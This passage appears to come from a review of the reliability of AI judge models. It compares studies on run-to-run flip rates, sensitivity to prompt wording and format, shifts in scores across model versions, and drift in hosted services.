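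Norman and colleagues' figures do not support, as a general rule, their conclusion that "the most reproducible judges are among the least valid". It is true of Qwen, but Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also had high alphas on MT-Bench (0.977 and 0.958), changed their verdicts on only about 4% of swapped cases, and were the two most accurate judges on JudgeBench.

Agreement between runs was lower on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench for 14 of the 17 judges. The exceptions were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. How close a case is depends partly on the judge, since a stronger model may easily detect an error in a mathematics answer that a weaker model cannot reliably detect. Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the built-in reasoning of several models, so their results may not hold when those models reason at length.

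### Verdicts at a higher temperature

The judges in both of those studies ran at temperature zero. Haldar and Hockenmaier used 0.6, the recommended setting for their three open models, and found much less agreement between runs. Each model judged the same material three times. One task was to label about 5,200 news summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. Another was to compare two chatbots in 761 MT-Bench conversations, with ties allowed.

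| Judge model | Alpha, news summaries | Alpha, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier describe the ratings as "almost arbitrary in the worst case". Alpha is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so random labels would give an alpha of zero. Llama's alpha of 0.33 is poor, but higher than that. With two labels, chance disagreement cannot exceed 50%, so two of Llama's runs disagreed on at most 34% of the summaries. For Qwen3, the limit is 11%.

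On MT-Bench, Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs in 61.3% of cases. When three verdicts are not all the same, at least two of the three pairs differ, so Qwen3's flip rate was at least 26%. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B, a later model of the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, had an alpha of 0.954 on MT-Bench in Norman and colleagues' test at temperature zero. Temperature probably explains much of the difference, although the instructions and the selection of cases also differed.

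The human raters also disagreed with one another about these conversations. Their alpha was 0.478, below Qwen3's agreement with itself. This doesn't show that Qwen3 was more consistent than a person, because no person rated the same conversation twice.

Haldar and Hockenmaier also had the models score summaries from 1 to 5 on four criteria. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 were fairly consistent on coherence and factual consistency, but all three models had low alphas for fluency. A judge's reliability can thus vary by criterion, even on the same text. Like kappa, however, alpha can be low simply because nearly all the scores are the same.

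Accuracy was much steadier than the verdicts. On the news summaries, Qwen3 was right 79.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32 points between runs. The evidence is weak for Haldar and Hockenmaier's conclusion that turning off random sampling makes judges less accurate. The loss was 0.2 to 0.7 points compared with an average single run, no more than the usual spread between runs.

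### Newer models and longer tasks

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested two of the newest models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, as judges of whole scientific papers. AI agents had written the papers as follow-ups to 15 published or recent studies. Each model graded the same 52 submissions four times, checking each paper, along with its code and logs, against a long list of conditions that scientists had helped to write. Some conditions concern integrity, such as whether the numbers in the paper match the logs, and others concern the research itself.

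| Share on which all four gradings agreed | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall grade of a submission | 86.5% | 57.7% |
| Pass or fail on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Single integrity conditions | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Single research conditions | 89.7% | 94.9% |

Opus was the more consistent judge of single conditions but the less consistent judge of whole submissions. A submission passes the integrity check only if it meets every integrity condition, so one changed answer can reverse the result. If each of 20 conditions had an independent 95% chance of getting the same answer in all four gradings, all 20 answers would stay the same only 36% of the time.

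A changed answer matters only if it changes the grade. If a submission clearly fails three conditions, the model's answer on a fourth can change between runs without affecting the grade. Lee and colleagues suggest that GPT-6 Astra's changes were more often on submissions like this, while Opus's were more often on conditions that decided whether a submission passed.

These percentages require all four gradings to agree, so they need converting before they can be compared with a flip rate, which requires only two to agree. Opus's four integrity verdicts were split on 16 of the 52 submissions. In a three-to-one split, three of the six pairs of gradings differ, and in an even split, four do. Opus's flip rate on integrity was therefore between 15% and 21%, and GPT-6 Astra's was between 7% and 9%. The estimates are rough because there were only 52 submissions, but the 95% intervals for agreement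 on the overall grade (79% to 94% for GPT-6 Astra and 47% to 68% for Opus) do not overlap.

GPT-6 Astra also gave the same verdict in every run on whether a submission passed both the integrity check and the completeness check that follows it. No submission ever passed both, so this consistency is not evidence of how the model would treat a borderline paper.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller recent model, gave different verdicts on 11 of 82 graded criteria, a flip rate of about 13%. Luna runs only at temperature 1, so users cannot lower the temperature to make its verdicts more consistent.

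Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. One, Jev, changed its verdict at least once in five runs on about 3% of yes-or-no questions about chemistry answers, a flip rate of between 1% and 2%. The other, Perplexity's Decider, returned identical verdicts and probabilities on every repeated case. This stability may be partly because the models write no reasoning, so two runs can't diverge at an early word. The comparison with Luna is uneven, though, because Jev's questions were simpler and the Decider's two runs were only minutes apart. The Decider's repeatable verdicts also often differed from human raters' verdicts. With one way of asking the questions, it chose the raters' exact level in 41% to 70% of graded cases, depending on the collection.

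### Why the results differ so much

Some studies find very little variation. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested the judge for its benchmark of language models for German public administration. The judge, GPT-4o Mini, ran at temperature zero with a fixed seed and scored 200 outputs per task ten times on measures such as whether an answer was faithful to its source. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The models in the benchmark differed by much more. On question answering, for example, their scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.70.

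Individual scores varied more than these averages. The typical standard deviation for one output across the ten runs was between 0.043 and 0.054. Averaging 200 scores divides a standard deviation of 0.05 by √200, or about 14, to give less than 0.004 and an interval about 0.014 wide. Averaging can therefore explain the narrow intervals even if the judge was not unusually consistent. The intervals were still about as wide as the typical gap between neighbouring models in the ranking. Yorke's rerun could likewise be described as either stable or unstable, because many single outcomes changed but the total barely moved.

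Dalerci and colleagues also found that when GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 scored the same outputs, the standard deviation between judges was two to four times the standard deviation between runs of one judge.

A judge's flip rate can depend heavily on how many of its cases are close. In Ayyagari's main experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its Arena-Hard verdicts when it compared the ten chatbots with an old version of GPT-4. In a pilot on 80 of the same questions, it changed about 2.9% when it compared two closely related models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite. Swapping the order of the two answers barely changed that rate. The closer match probably explains part of the increase, but the pilot also let the judge write its verdict as free text, while the main experiment required a fixed form.

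Haiku looks even less exceptional in Norman and colleagues' results. With stored replies switched off, its alpha on MT-Bench was 0.935, slightly below the average for the 17 judges, and about 4% of its single verdicts differed from the majority. A buyer who chose Haiku because of the 0.13% figure could find it no steadier than its competitors on different cases.

The scale also matters, because a finer one has more boundaries for a judgment to cross. Suppose that a judge's assessments are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that two runs differ by 0.2 on average. With a single pass mark, the verdict would change in about 2% of cases. If the judge instead sorted the same assessments into ten grades, there would be nine boundaries, and the grade would change in about 18% of cases. Almost all of those changes would be by one grade. That may hardly matter to a writer who wants feedback on an essay,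 but it would matter to one whose grade is next to the pass mark.

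## Changes of wording, format and criteria

Suppose a grant office asks a judge model whether an applicant's budget is realistic. Changing "realistic" to "plausible" is a paraphrase that leaves the question much the same, so a different verdict is an inconsistency. But if the office asks whether the budget is "as low as possible", it has changed the criterion, and the same budget can rightly pass one test and fail the other.

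Many real edits are hard to classify. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) test only typos, line breaks and single synonyms, because they regard a full rewording of a judge's instructions as a new measuring instrument. Format changes are also hard to classify. Asking for only a label, instead of reasons and a label, may leave the criteria the same, but it changes how the judge reaches its verdict.

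### Eight sets of instructions for one judge

Yorke measured the effects of new instructions and of plain reruns on the same 500 Arena-Hard questions, each with one fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. A pinned version of GPT-4.1 judged each pair at temperature zero, once in each order, using five labels from a clear win for one answer to a clear win for the other. Yorke coded the labels from −2 to 2 and averaged the scores from the two orders. A positive average counted as a win for GPT-4.1 mini, a negative one as a loss and zero as a tie.

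The eight setups were all the combinations of three choices:

- **Criteria:** The default instructions tell the judge to weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision and creativity, and to look for errors and missing information. The alternative puts accuracy first, even when the less accurate answer is more helpful.
- **Output:** The judge either reasons before its verdict or returns only a label.
- **Description:** The judge either receives no description of the task or reads that the question comes from a coding-assistance task.

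Yorke ran the default setup three times and the others twice each, all on one day. In the table, the total score ranges from 0 to 100, and 50 means the two models are tied.

| Change to the default setup | Change in total score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Outcomes that differ when this setup is rerun | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | 21.2% | – |
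| Coding description | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |
| Accuracy first, label only | −3.96 | 46.6% | 2.0% | 35.0 points |

To remove run-to-run noise from the comparison, Yorke subtracts the average of the two setups' rerun rates from the share of outcomes that differ from the default. For the label-only setup, that gives 41.6 − (21.2 + 5.6)/2, or 28.2 points.

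A case with two possible verdicts shows why this works. If the judge returns "pass" with probability p under one set of instructions and q under another, one run of each will differ with probability p(1−q) + q(1−p). The average flip rate of the two setups is p(1−p) + q(1−q). The excess is the first expression minus the second, which simplifies to (p−q)². It is zero whenever the instructions don't change the probabilities, however noisy the judge is.

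The excess is the square of the gap, so it doesn't measure the share of cases that the instructions affect. If new instructions raised the probability of "pass" from 0.5 to 0.7 on every application, 20 more applicants in a hundred would pass, but the excess would be only 4 points. An excess can also appear when a judge becomes more consistent without changing its more likely verdict. For example, raising the probability of "pass" from 0.7 to 1 gives an excess of 9 points.

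The size of the excess also depends on the baseline. If Yorke subtracts only the default setup's rerun rate, the excess falls to 20.5 points for label-only output, 5.7 for accuracy-first criteria and 2.1 for the coding description. The 95% interval for the coding description includes zero. Most of that description's effect came from the 247 mathematics questions in the set, for which it was false. On the 253 coding questions, where it was true, Yorke could not distinguish its effect from that of a rerun.

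### Why the total barely moves

The verdict changed on 105 questions between the first two default runs. It moved towards GPT-4.1 mini on 56 and towards o3-mini on 49, so the changes mostly cancelled out. If all 105 had moved a single step in the same direction on the five-step scale, the total would have shifted by about 5 points.

Accuracy-first criteria had a similarly small effect on the total, although more than a quarter of the outcomes differed from those under the default criteria. Either set of criteria gives nearly the same overall comparison of these two models, but the choice can change which answer to a particular question is judged better.

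Even a one-point change can affect a model's rank on a crowded leaderboard. Yorke placed GPT-4.1 mini among 27 other models using Arena-Hard's own scoring method, and it ranked 11th, 7th and 11th in the three unchanged runs.

Close cases changed most often. When a question's average score under the default setup was zero, a rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time, compared with about 5% for the clearest wins and losses. New instructions increased the rate of change over a plain rerun most, by 23.4 percentage points, for questions with an average score of 1 or −1, so they also changed many verdicts that were not especially close. Only 131 of 496 questions had the same outcome in all 17 runs.

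These rates are probably higher than usual, because Yorke chose two models that were almost equally good. The rule for combining the two orders has a smaller effect. It counts a tie in one order and a slight preference in the other as a win. When Yorke counts such results as ties instead, the default rerun rate falls from 21.2% to 19.3%.

### A steadier judge with more ties

The label-only setup was much more consistent than the default, perhaps because the model writes no reasoning that could diverge between runs. It also produced ties on 43.5% of questions, up from 18.5% with the default. With the change, 31.4% of questions became ties, 6.2% stopped being ties and 4.0% switched winner.

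The lower rerun rate doesn't show that these ties are correct. A judge that reasons at length may invent differences between two equally good answers, and a judge that returns only a label may miss a real error. The cause is also unclear, because the label-only instructions omit both the explanation and the steps in which the judge first writes its own answer, then compares the two answers with it and corrects their mistakes.

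Some ties may come from position bias. If a judge slightly prefers whichever answer comes first, its verdicts in the two orders are +1 and −1, and Yorke's scoring records a tie.

Yorke could check the answers to one programming question by running them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three of the question's examples, and o3-mini's passed them all. In a May experiment, the default setup declared the failing program the decisive winner. The accuracy-first criteria favoured the working program, and so did the default setup when Yorke repeated it in August. In this case, repeating the same request was enough to reverse a clear mistake.

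### Rewording the same criteria

Yorke compares whole packages of instructions. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) comes closer to testing paraphrase alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether six models had given harmful replies to 400 requests from HarmBench, a safety test. Zhang wrote 12 versions of the judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. They asked for either a claim-by-claim analysis or an overall judgment, with or without an expert persona for the judge. Each of these four combinations had three versions that differed only in phrasing.

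The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% across the 12 versions. Changing only the phrasing shifted the share by up to 20.1 points. For GPT-4.1's replies, the share varied by only 2.1 points across all versions.

Zhang did not rerun any version unchanged, but run-to-run noise is very unlikely to explain a 20-point gap. Even with a flip rate of 20%, the standard deviation of a rate over 400 replies would be about 1.6 points. The third phrasing also gave DeepSeek V3 the highest rate in all four combinations, which suggests a consistent difference in strictness.

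Copyright requests produced most of the disagreement. The share of harmful verdicts on them varied by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 in any other category. All 12 versions define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour, and it is unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text meets that definition. When the criteria are unclear, a slight difference in tone may change the verdict. A clear rule about copyrighted text would probably help more than searching for neutral phrasing. Zhang has no human labels for these replies, so the results cannot show which version was most accurate.

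Instructions matter less when the judge can compare an answer with a known correct answer. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models judge 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers provided. On average, 96.5% of the models' verdicts were right, and neither more detailed instructions nor less reasoning effort changed this much. The figure may be slightly too high, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff took a verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the 60 setups agreed on it.

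Detailed instructions did change the kind of mistakes judges made. The share of errors in which a judge passed a wrong answer fell by 28.9 percentage points. At an accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes about 21 mistakes in 600, so roughly six would be right answers failed instead of wrong answers passed. Accuracy would look the same, but the errors would harm different people.

The choice of scale also affected the ratings. In another task, the same ten models rated how toxic sentences were, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared the ratings with human averages on a scale from 1 to 7. When the models used a scale from −3 to 3, their ratings were on average 0.31 points too high after conversion to the 1-to-7 scale. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral", not as the midpoint between mild and severe toxicity. Longer instructions that explained the scale reduced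 the error.

### Typos, line breaks and synonyms

Choi and colleagues made much smaller edits to the judges' instructions. Seven judge models scored summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and images at temperature zero. Each judge used the original and three altered versions: one with typos in five prominent words, one with three extra line breaks and one with synonyms for five verbs or adjectives.

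Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how good each text is from all the scores it received. For each of the four versions of the instructions, Choi and colleagues calculated how much this estimate varied among texts with the same score. Their consistency measure is the standard deviation of the four results divided by the mean, and they accept values up to 0.1.

No judge met this standard on every criterion. GPT-4o scored 0.05 or 0.06 for the relevance, factual consistency and fluency of summaries, but 0.29 for their coherence. GPT-4o mini scored 0.04 for relevance and 0.92 for factual consistency. Judgments of images were the most sensitive, with values from 0.16 to 1.32.

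More detailed instructions often made judgments more consistent. When GPT-4o judged how natural a conversation was, its value fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with more detail, and to 0.01 when it also reasoned step by step. But step-by-step reasoning made GPT-4o mini less consistent on all five criteria for conversations.

The measure misses changes that shift every score by the same amount. If a typo raised every score by one point, texts that shared a score before would still share one, and the measure would be zero, even though applicants just below the pass mark would now pass. Choi and colleagues also have no reruns with unchanged inputs to compare with, so some of the inconsistency they report may be run-to-run noise.

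A judge can also react to superficial features of the answer it is judging. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) present a tool from the research organisation RAND that tests judges by editing the answers but not the instructions. They tried it on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick. The table gives the average share of verdicts that matched the expected one.

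| Edit to the answer | HarmBench | FORTRESS (security risks) | PERSUADE (student essays) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, exact duplicate | 68.2% | 83.3% | 37.5% |
| Spacing or indentation, three tests | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% | 35.0–52.5% |
| Paraphrase | 71.7% | 57.5% | 60.0% |

The results for exact duplicates cast doubt on Dev and colleagues' conclusion that changes in layout harm judges more than changes in wording. The judges missed the expected score on most duplicates of the student essays, so layout alone cannot explain their errors on the reformatted essays. On FORTRESS, paraphrases did more damage than layout changes. Only HarmBench clearly fits the conclusion. Most tests used just ten answers, so a single verdict changes one judge's result by 10 percentage points. The table is better evidence that a test of edits needs unedited duplicates for comparison.

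### Where format affects the verdict inside the model

Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked inside five open models for the source of format effects. In one example, Gemma 3 12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. These replies contradict each other only if a 3 counts as "similar", which the requests didn't define. Some disagreement between formats may come from the lack of a rule for matching their answers.

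Feldhus and colleagues traced which of the model's components influenced a rating and which influenced a yes-or-no answer. Some components in the middle and later layers influenced both, while others, mostly near the output, influenced only one. They propose that the shared components form a judgment, that the others turn it into a word, and that most of the inconsistency arises in this last step.

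To test this, they recorded the activity of the shared components while a model processed a prompt for a top rating, then copied it into a run that would otherwise have produced "No". If the shared components carry the judgment, the answer should become positive. With Qwen2.5 7B, the answer became positive in at least 99% of cases on four of five tasks.

The evidence from the other models is weaker. Across all the models, the transfer changed the answer in more than half of cases for only seven of the 24 combinations of model and task. Feldhus and colleagues think that the output components in the other combinations did not respond to the copied activity, and they cite smaller interventions on the shared components that did change the output. Alternatively, these models may represent a judgment differently for each format. The explanation is therefore convincing for Qwen2.5 7B and tentative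 for the rest. Where it holds, a developer with access to the model's internals could read the judgment directly from the shared components and avoid part of the format effect.

### Is sensitivity to wording an artifact of grading?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that models are much less sensitive to wording than earlier research suggested. Simple grading software may look for an answer in one fixed form and mark a correct answer wrong when the model phrases it differently. A new prompt can then change the score by changing only how the model phrases its answers.

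Seven models answered questions from six collections, with 12 wordings of the request. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma 2's accuracy across wordings was 28 percentage points with simple automatic scoring and 0.5 points when Gemini 2.0 Flash judged whether each answer was correct. On mathematics problems, where the scoring software could recognise equivalent formulas, the results were about as stable as with a model judge.

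This is strong evidence that rigid grading exaggerated some earlier results, but it doesn't show that single answers are stable. Human graders checked the answers to 50 questions from each collection under all 12 wordings. On 27% of the questions, at least one wording changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 48%. As in Yorke's experiment, a steady average hid many individual changes, although Hua and colleagues did not measure how many would have occurred on a rerun with the same wording.

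Two studies from 2026 report larger effects, but they edited the questions themselves, while Hua and colleagues changed only the surrounding request and the answer format. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on questions rewritten with synonyms or a different sentence structure. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, synonyms lowered accuracy by 7.72 points on average and new sentence structures by 1.64.

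Some of the synonyms changed the meaning. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, the correct answer "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might also hesitate over that, so the 7.72-point drop probably overstates sensitivity to paraphrases that keep the meaning. Rigid grading can't explain the whole effect, because synonyms also lowered scores by 1.25 points out of 50 on a set of clinical questions where a model graded free-form answers.

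*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) added typos, stray characters and other edits to standard test questions. The most damaging word-level edit, such as a typo or extra spacing, lowered accuracy by an average of 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning. Paraphrases lowered it by 0.4 points for Opus and 5.7 for GPT-5. A single type of edit changed the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases. Romanou and colleagues attribute up to half of the variance in a model's results to such edits, but they ran each test once, so that share includes any run-to-run noise.

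All three studies test models on questions with known answers, and none rewords a judge's instructions. Hua and colleagues gave their judge the correct answer, and the judges that Vaugrante and Hagendorff found so accurate had it too. Zhang's judge had to decide what counts as harmful, and Yorke's had to decide which answer was better, with no answer key. A model that decides whether a research proposal is "promising" has a task more like that of Zhang's and Yorke's judges, so stable results from grading against an answer key are a poor reason to expect that the wording of its instructions won't matter.

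## Changes of model version and of the service behind a model name

An organisation that upgrades its judge model knows when the change happened and can compare the two versions. If the provider changes something behind the same model name, users may not know. Once the provider retires a version, outsiders usually can't run it again to check an old verdict. Chen, Zaharia and Zou drew early attention to changes between versions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), which compared dated snapshots released months apart.

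### What an upgrade changes

A newer or larger judge is not always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had eight models judge the same answers from four datasets. Four were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the other four were successive releases of MiniMax's M2 model.

Three of the datasets ask which of two answers is better. Testing each of the six upgrades on these datasets gave 18 tests, and only two showed an accuracy gain that remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Both gains came from the step from the smallest Qwen3 model to the next size. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, that step raised accuracy from 46.3% to 61.7%. The smallest model had done no better than guessing, which would be right about half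 the time. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 percentage points from one MiniMax release to the next. Many verdicts can still change when accuracy does not. For example, a new judge that corrects 40 of the old one's mistakes and makes 40 new ones gives different verdicts on 80 cases.

Position bias shrank but did not disappear. When Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, the smallest Qwen3 judge changed 32% of its LLMBar verdicts. The MiniMax judges changed 11.7% to 14.7%, with the newest release at 14.7%.

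Scores can also shift up or down together. *LLM Judges as Raters* compared five pairs of models on 977 Brazilian practice essays, scored from 0 to 1,000.

| Change of judge | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

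Two successive Sonnet upgrades moved the scores in opposite directions, so newer judges aren't necessarily stricter. The usual check on a judge, the correlation between its scores and human scores, would have missed the larger shift because correlation doesn't depend on how high or low the scores are overall. The correlation was 0.51 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.53 for Sonnet 4.6, but at a school with a fixed pass mark, many more students would have failed after that upgrade.

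### Linking two versions' scores

Suppose applications to a grant office averaged 70 points in March under the old judge and 64 in June under the new one. The June applications may have been worse, or the new judge may be stricter. To find out, the office can have the new judge rescore 100 of the March applications. If their average falls from 70 to 62, the new judge is about 8 points stricter. June's average of 64 then corresponds to 72 on the old scale, so the June applications were slightly better than the March ones.

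*LLM Judges as Raters* tested this kind of correction on the switch from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6. Without it, the 133-point shift would look like a sharp decline in students' writing. Adjusting each version's scores with 100 anchor essays reduced the false decline to 0.1 points on average, but a single adjustment could be wrong by about 13 points in either direction.

Detecting a shift can take fewer essays, since 20 were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point Opus shift reliably took about 100. The gap between two versions' scores for the same essay had a standard deviation of 47 to 104 points, depending on the pair of versions. The average gap over 20 essays therefore has a standard error of about 11 to 23 points (the standard deviation divided by √20), which makes a 19-point shift hard to tell from chance.

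This kind of correction assumes that the new judge ranks cases in much the same order as the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this assumption by having three pairs of downloadable models score several hundred machine-learning research proposals.

- **Qwen 3.5 to 3.6:** Scores rose by about a third of a standard deviation, and the new version was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Adding a constant can repair most of this change in the average.
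- **Gemma 3 to 4:** The new version was stricter with weak proposals, by 0.80 standard deviations, and more lenient with strong ones, by 0.43. These changes largely cancelled out in the average. They may even be an improvement, since the new version separated sound proposals from flawed ones much more clearly, but its scores are not comparable with the old ones.
- **Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2:** The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and no formula can recover an order from identical scores. The model still wrote specific reasons for each proposal and listed more defects in flawed proposals than in sound ones. Rewording the instructions restored some of the spread.

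If a funder supported the top 30% of proposals, changing the model version would replace 37% of the winners for Qwen, 39% for Gemma and 59% for Mistral. Some of this is run-to-run noise, because the judges ran at a temperature of 0.6. Changing the version would replace more of the winners than rerunning the same version would, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral.

Individual scores are hard to convert between versions even where the average is easy to correct. For both Qwen and Gemma, the best straight-line formula for converting old scores into new ones explained less than 8% of the variation across proposals in the gap between the two versions' scores. Two proposals with the same old score can get different new scores, but a formula that uses only the old score converts both to the same number. A funder who wants to know which old applications would have scored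 high enough under the new version therefore has to score them all again.

It also matters which cases both versions judge. On 48 test proposals, half of them chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4. On a larger and more ordinary set, it was 0.73 standard deviations stricter, and the two versions put 33% of proposals on opposite sides of the cut-off. A correction based on the 48 test proposals reduced that share to 19%.

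### Changes behind a fixed name

Some model names are designed to switch to newer snapshots as they are released. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias that points to the latest dated snapshot of that version, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" names one fixed snapshot. A user who wants to keep a judge on one snapshot has to know whether its name is an alias.

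Even a pinned model's behaviour can change. Anthropic promises not to change the weights (the model's parameters) behind a fixed name. It may still change the software that routes requests, screens them for safety and picks words, which it acknowledges occasionally causes minor differences in behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) adds that providers may change their hardware to improve performance, or alter the model itself to block newly discovered ways around its safety rules. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes these changes from secretly substituting another model. The provider may sincerely consider the model the same, even though its configuration no longer matches the one somebody tested.

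Outsiders can sometimes detect such changes from the probabilities the model assigns to words. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* describes a method that can detect a single step of further training. The method works only where the provider reveals those probabilities. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, 23% of the reachable services did.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, uses a judge model's verdicts instead to detect that it has changed. A company that monitors its chatbot with a judge model may see the average score fall and not know whether the chatbot or the judge has changed. Li keeps a fixed set of replies with human scores and has the current judge score them at regular intervals. A change in the chatbot cannot affect those old replies, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones changes, the judge has changed. When Li replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini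 3.5 Flash partway through, the method detected a change of judge in all 60 runs.

A common alternative is to repeat a significance test at the 5% level whenever a new score arrives. In Li's experiment, this raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed, because each repetition adds another chance of a false positive.

### Identical requests on the same day and the next

In *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, Zhu and Zhang (2026) describe a failed attempt to study whether a judge model could tell from a half-finished solution to an arithmetic problem whether the final answer would be right. They fixed in advance how consistent the judge had to be before the study could begin, and it never met that standard over two campaigns and 52,988 request attempts. The judge in the main tests was a dated snapshot of Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Plus, running at temperature zero.

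In the first campaign, the judge read part of each of four solutions to the same problem and estimated the probability that each was correct. Zhu and Zhang asked every question twice, swapping the meanings of the labels A and B the second time, and averaged the results. An earlier version without this step had failed badly because swapping the labels tended to reverse the ranking of the solutions.

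A repeat typically changed an averaged probability by 0.007, well within the limit of 0.03, but the ranking of the four solutions was not steady. Zhu and Zhang measured how well the rankings agreed with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same and around 0 when they are unrelated. The median correlation across 31 groups of solutions was 0.40, well below the required 0.90.

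Both results can be true because in about 84% of the problems, the four solutions were either all correct or all wrong, so there was nothing to rank. In a typical group, the two closest probabilities differed by 0.0000000003, so a change of 0.007 could easily reverse their order. Averaging over more calls would not have solved the problem. Zhu and Zhang simulated designs with up to 748,000 calls, 500 times each, and none ever met the standard.

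In the second campaign, the judge ranked ten solutions at once. Zhu and Zhang sent 100 requests, then sent them again at least 24 hours later without changing a character. The judge gave the same ranking in 78% of cases, while the standard required 99%.

The harm depends on what the ranking is used for. The top solution changed in 5 of the 100 cases, so a funder choosing only the winner from each list would have chosen differently in those five. Any two solutions kept their order 98.6% of the time, but ten solutions make 45 pairs, and reversing any one pair changes the full ranking. If pairs changed independently, the full ranking would stay the same only about half the time.

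Zhu and Zhang at first called the problem "overnight drift" because they assumed that something in the service had changed between the two runs. They tested this by sending the 100 requests five times on each of two days, with at least two hours between runs. Two runs from the same day typically gave the same ranking in 80.5% of cases, and two runs from different days did so in 80.0%. If the service had changed overnight, runs from different days should have agreed clearly less often, but almost all the disagreement was already present between runs from the same day.

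A second round over five days gave nearly the same figures, 81.5% and 81.0%. Same-day agreement was 78% on one day and between 80% and 82.5% on the others. Seven days are too few to rule out a change in the service at some other time. But two conflicting verdicts a day apart are weak evidence that the provider has changed the model.

### Other providers and self-hosting

Switching providers did not solve the problem. Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests to four providers, again five times a day on two days. They also recorded the system fingerprint, a code that some providers return with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it.

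| Model | Same ranking in two runs on one day | System fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.9% | one constant value |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.0% | 19 values in one day |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 77.5% | none |
| Mistral Small | 74.0% | none |

For every model, agreement between days was within half a percentage point of agreement within a day. The fingerprints did not help predict which replies would match. With GPT-4.1, pairs of replies with the same fingerprint agreed slightly less often (85.4%) than pairs with different ones (88.4%). About 12% of DeepSeek's rankings changed even though its fingerprint never did, so an auditor who checked only the model name and the fingerprint would have missed those changes.

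Zhu and Zhang also ran a downloadable model on their own hardware with batch-invariant software, which is meant to make replies independent of how busy the server is. When the server handled one request at a time, 98.7% of rankings matched between runs. With eight other streams of requests in the background, the figure fell to 89.3%, so about eight times as many rankings differed.

Zhu and Zhang describe the result under load as back in the range of the hosted services. That is true if malformed rankings count as disagreements, which lowers agreement to 83.0%. Without them, agreement is 89.3%, slightly better than the best hosted service. The test involved one model and one type of graphics chip, and the cause of the remaining variation is unknown. Still, people who host their own judge have a reason to measure its consistency under normal traffic, even if the software is supposed to give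 repeatable results.

### Why these rates are a worst case

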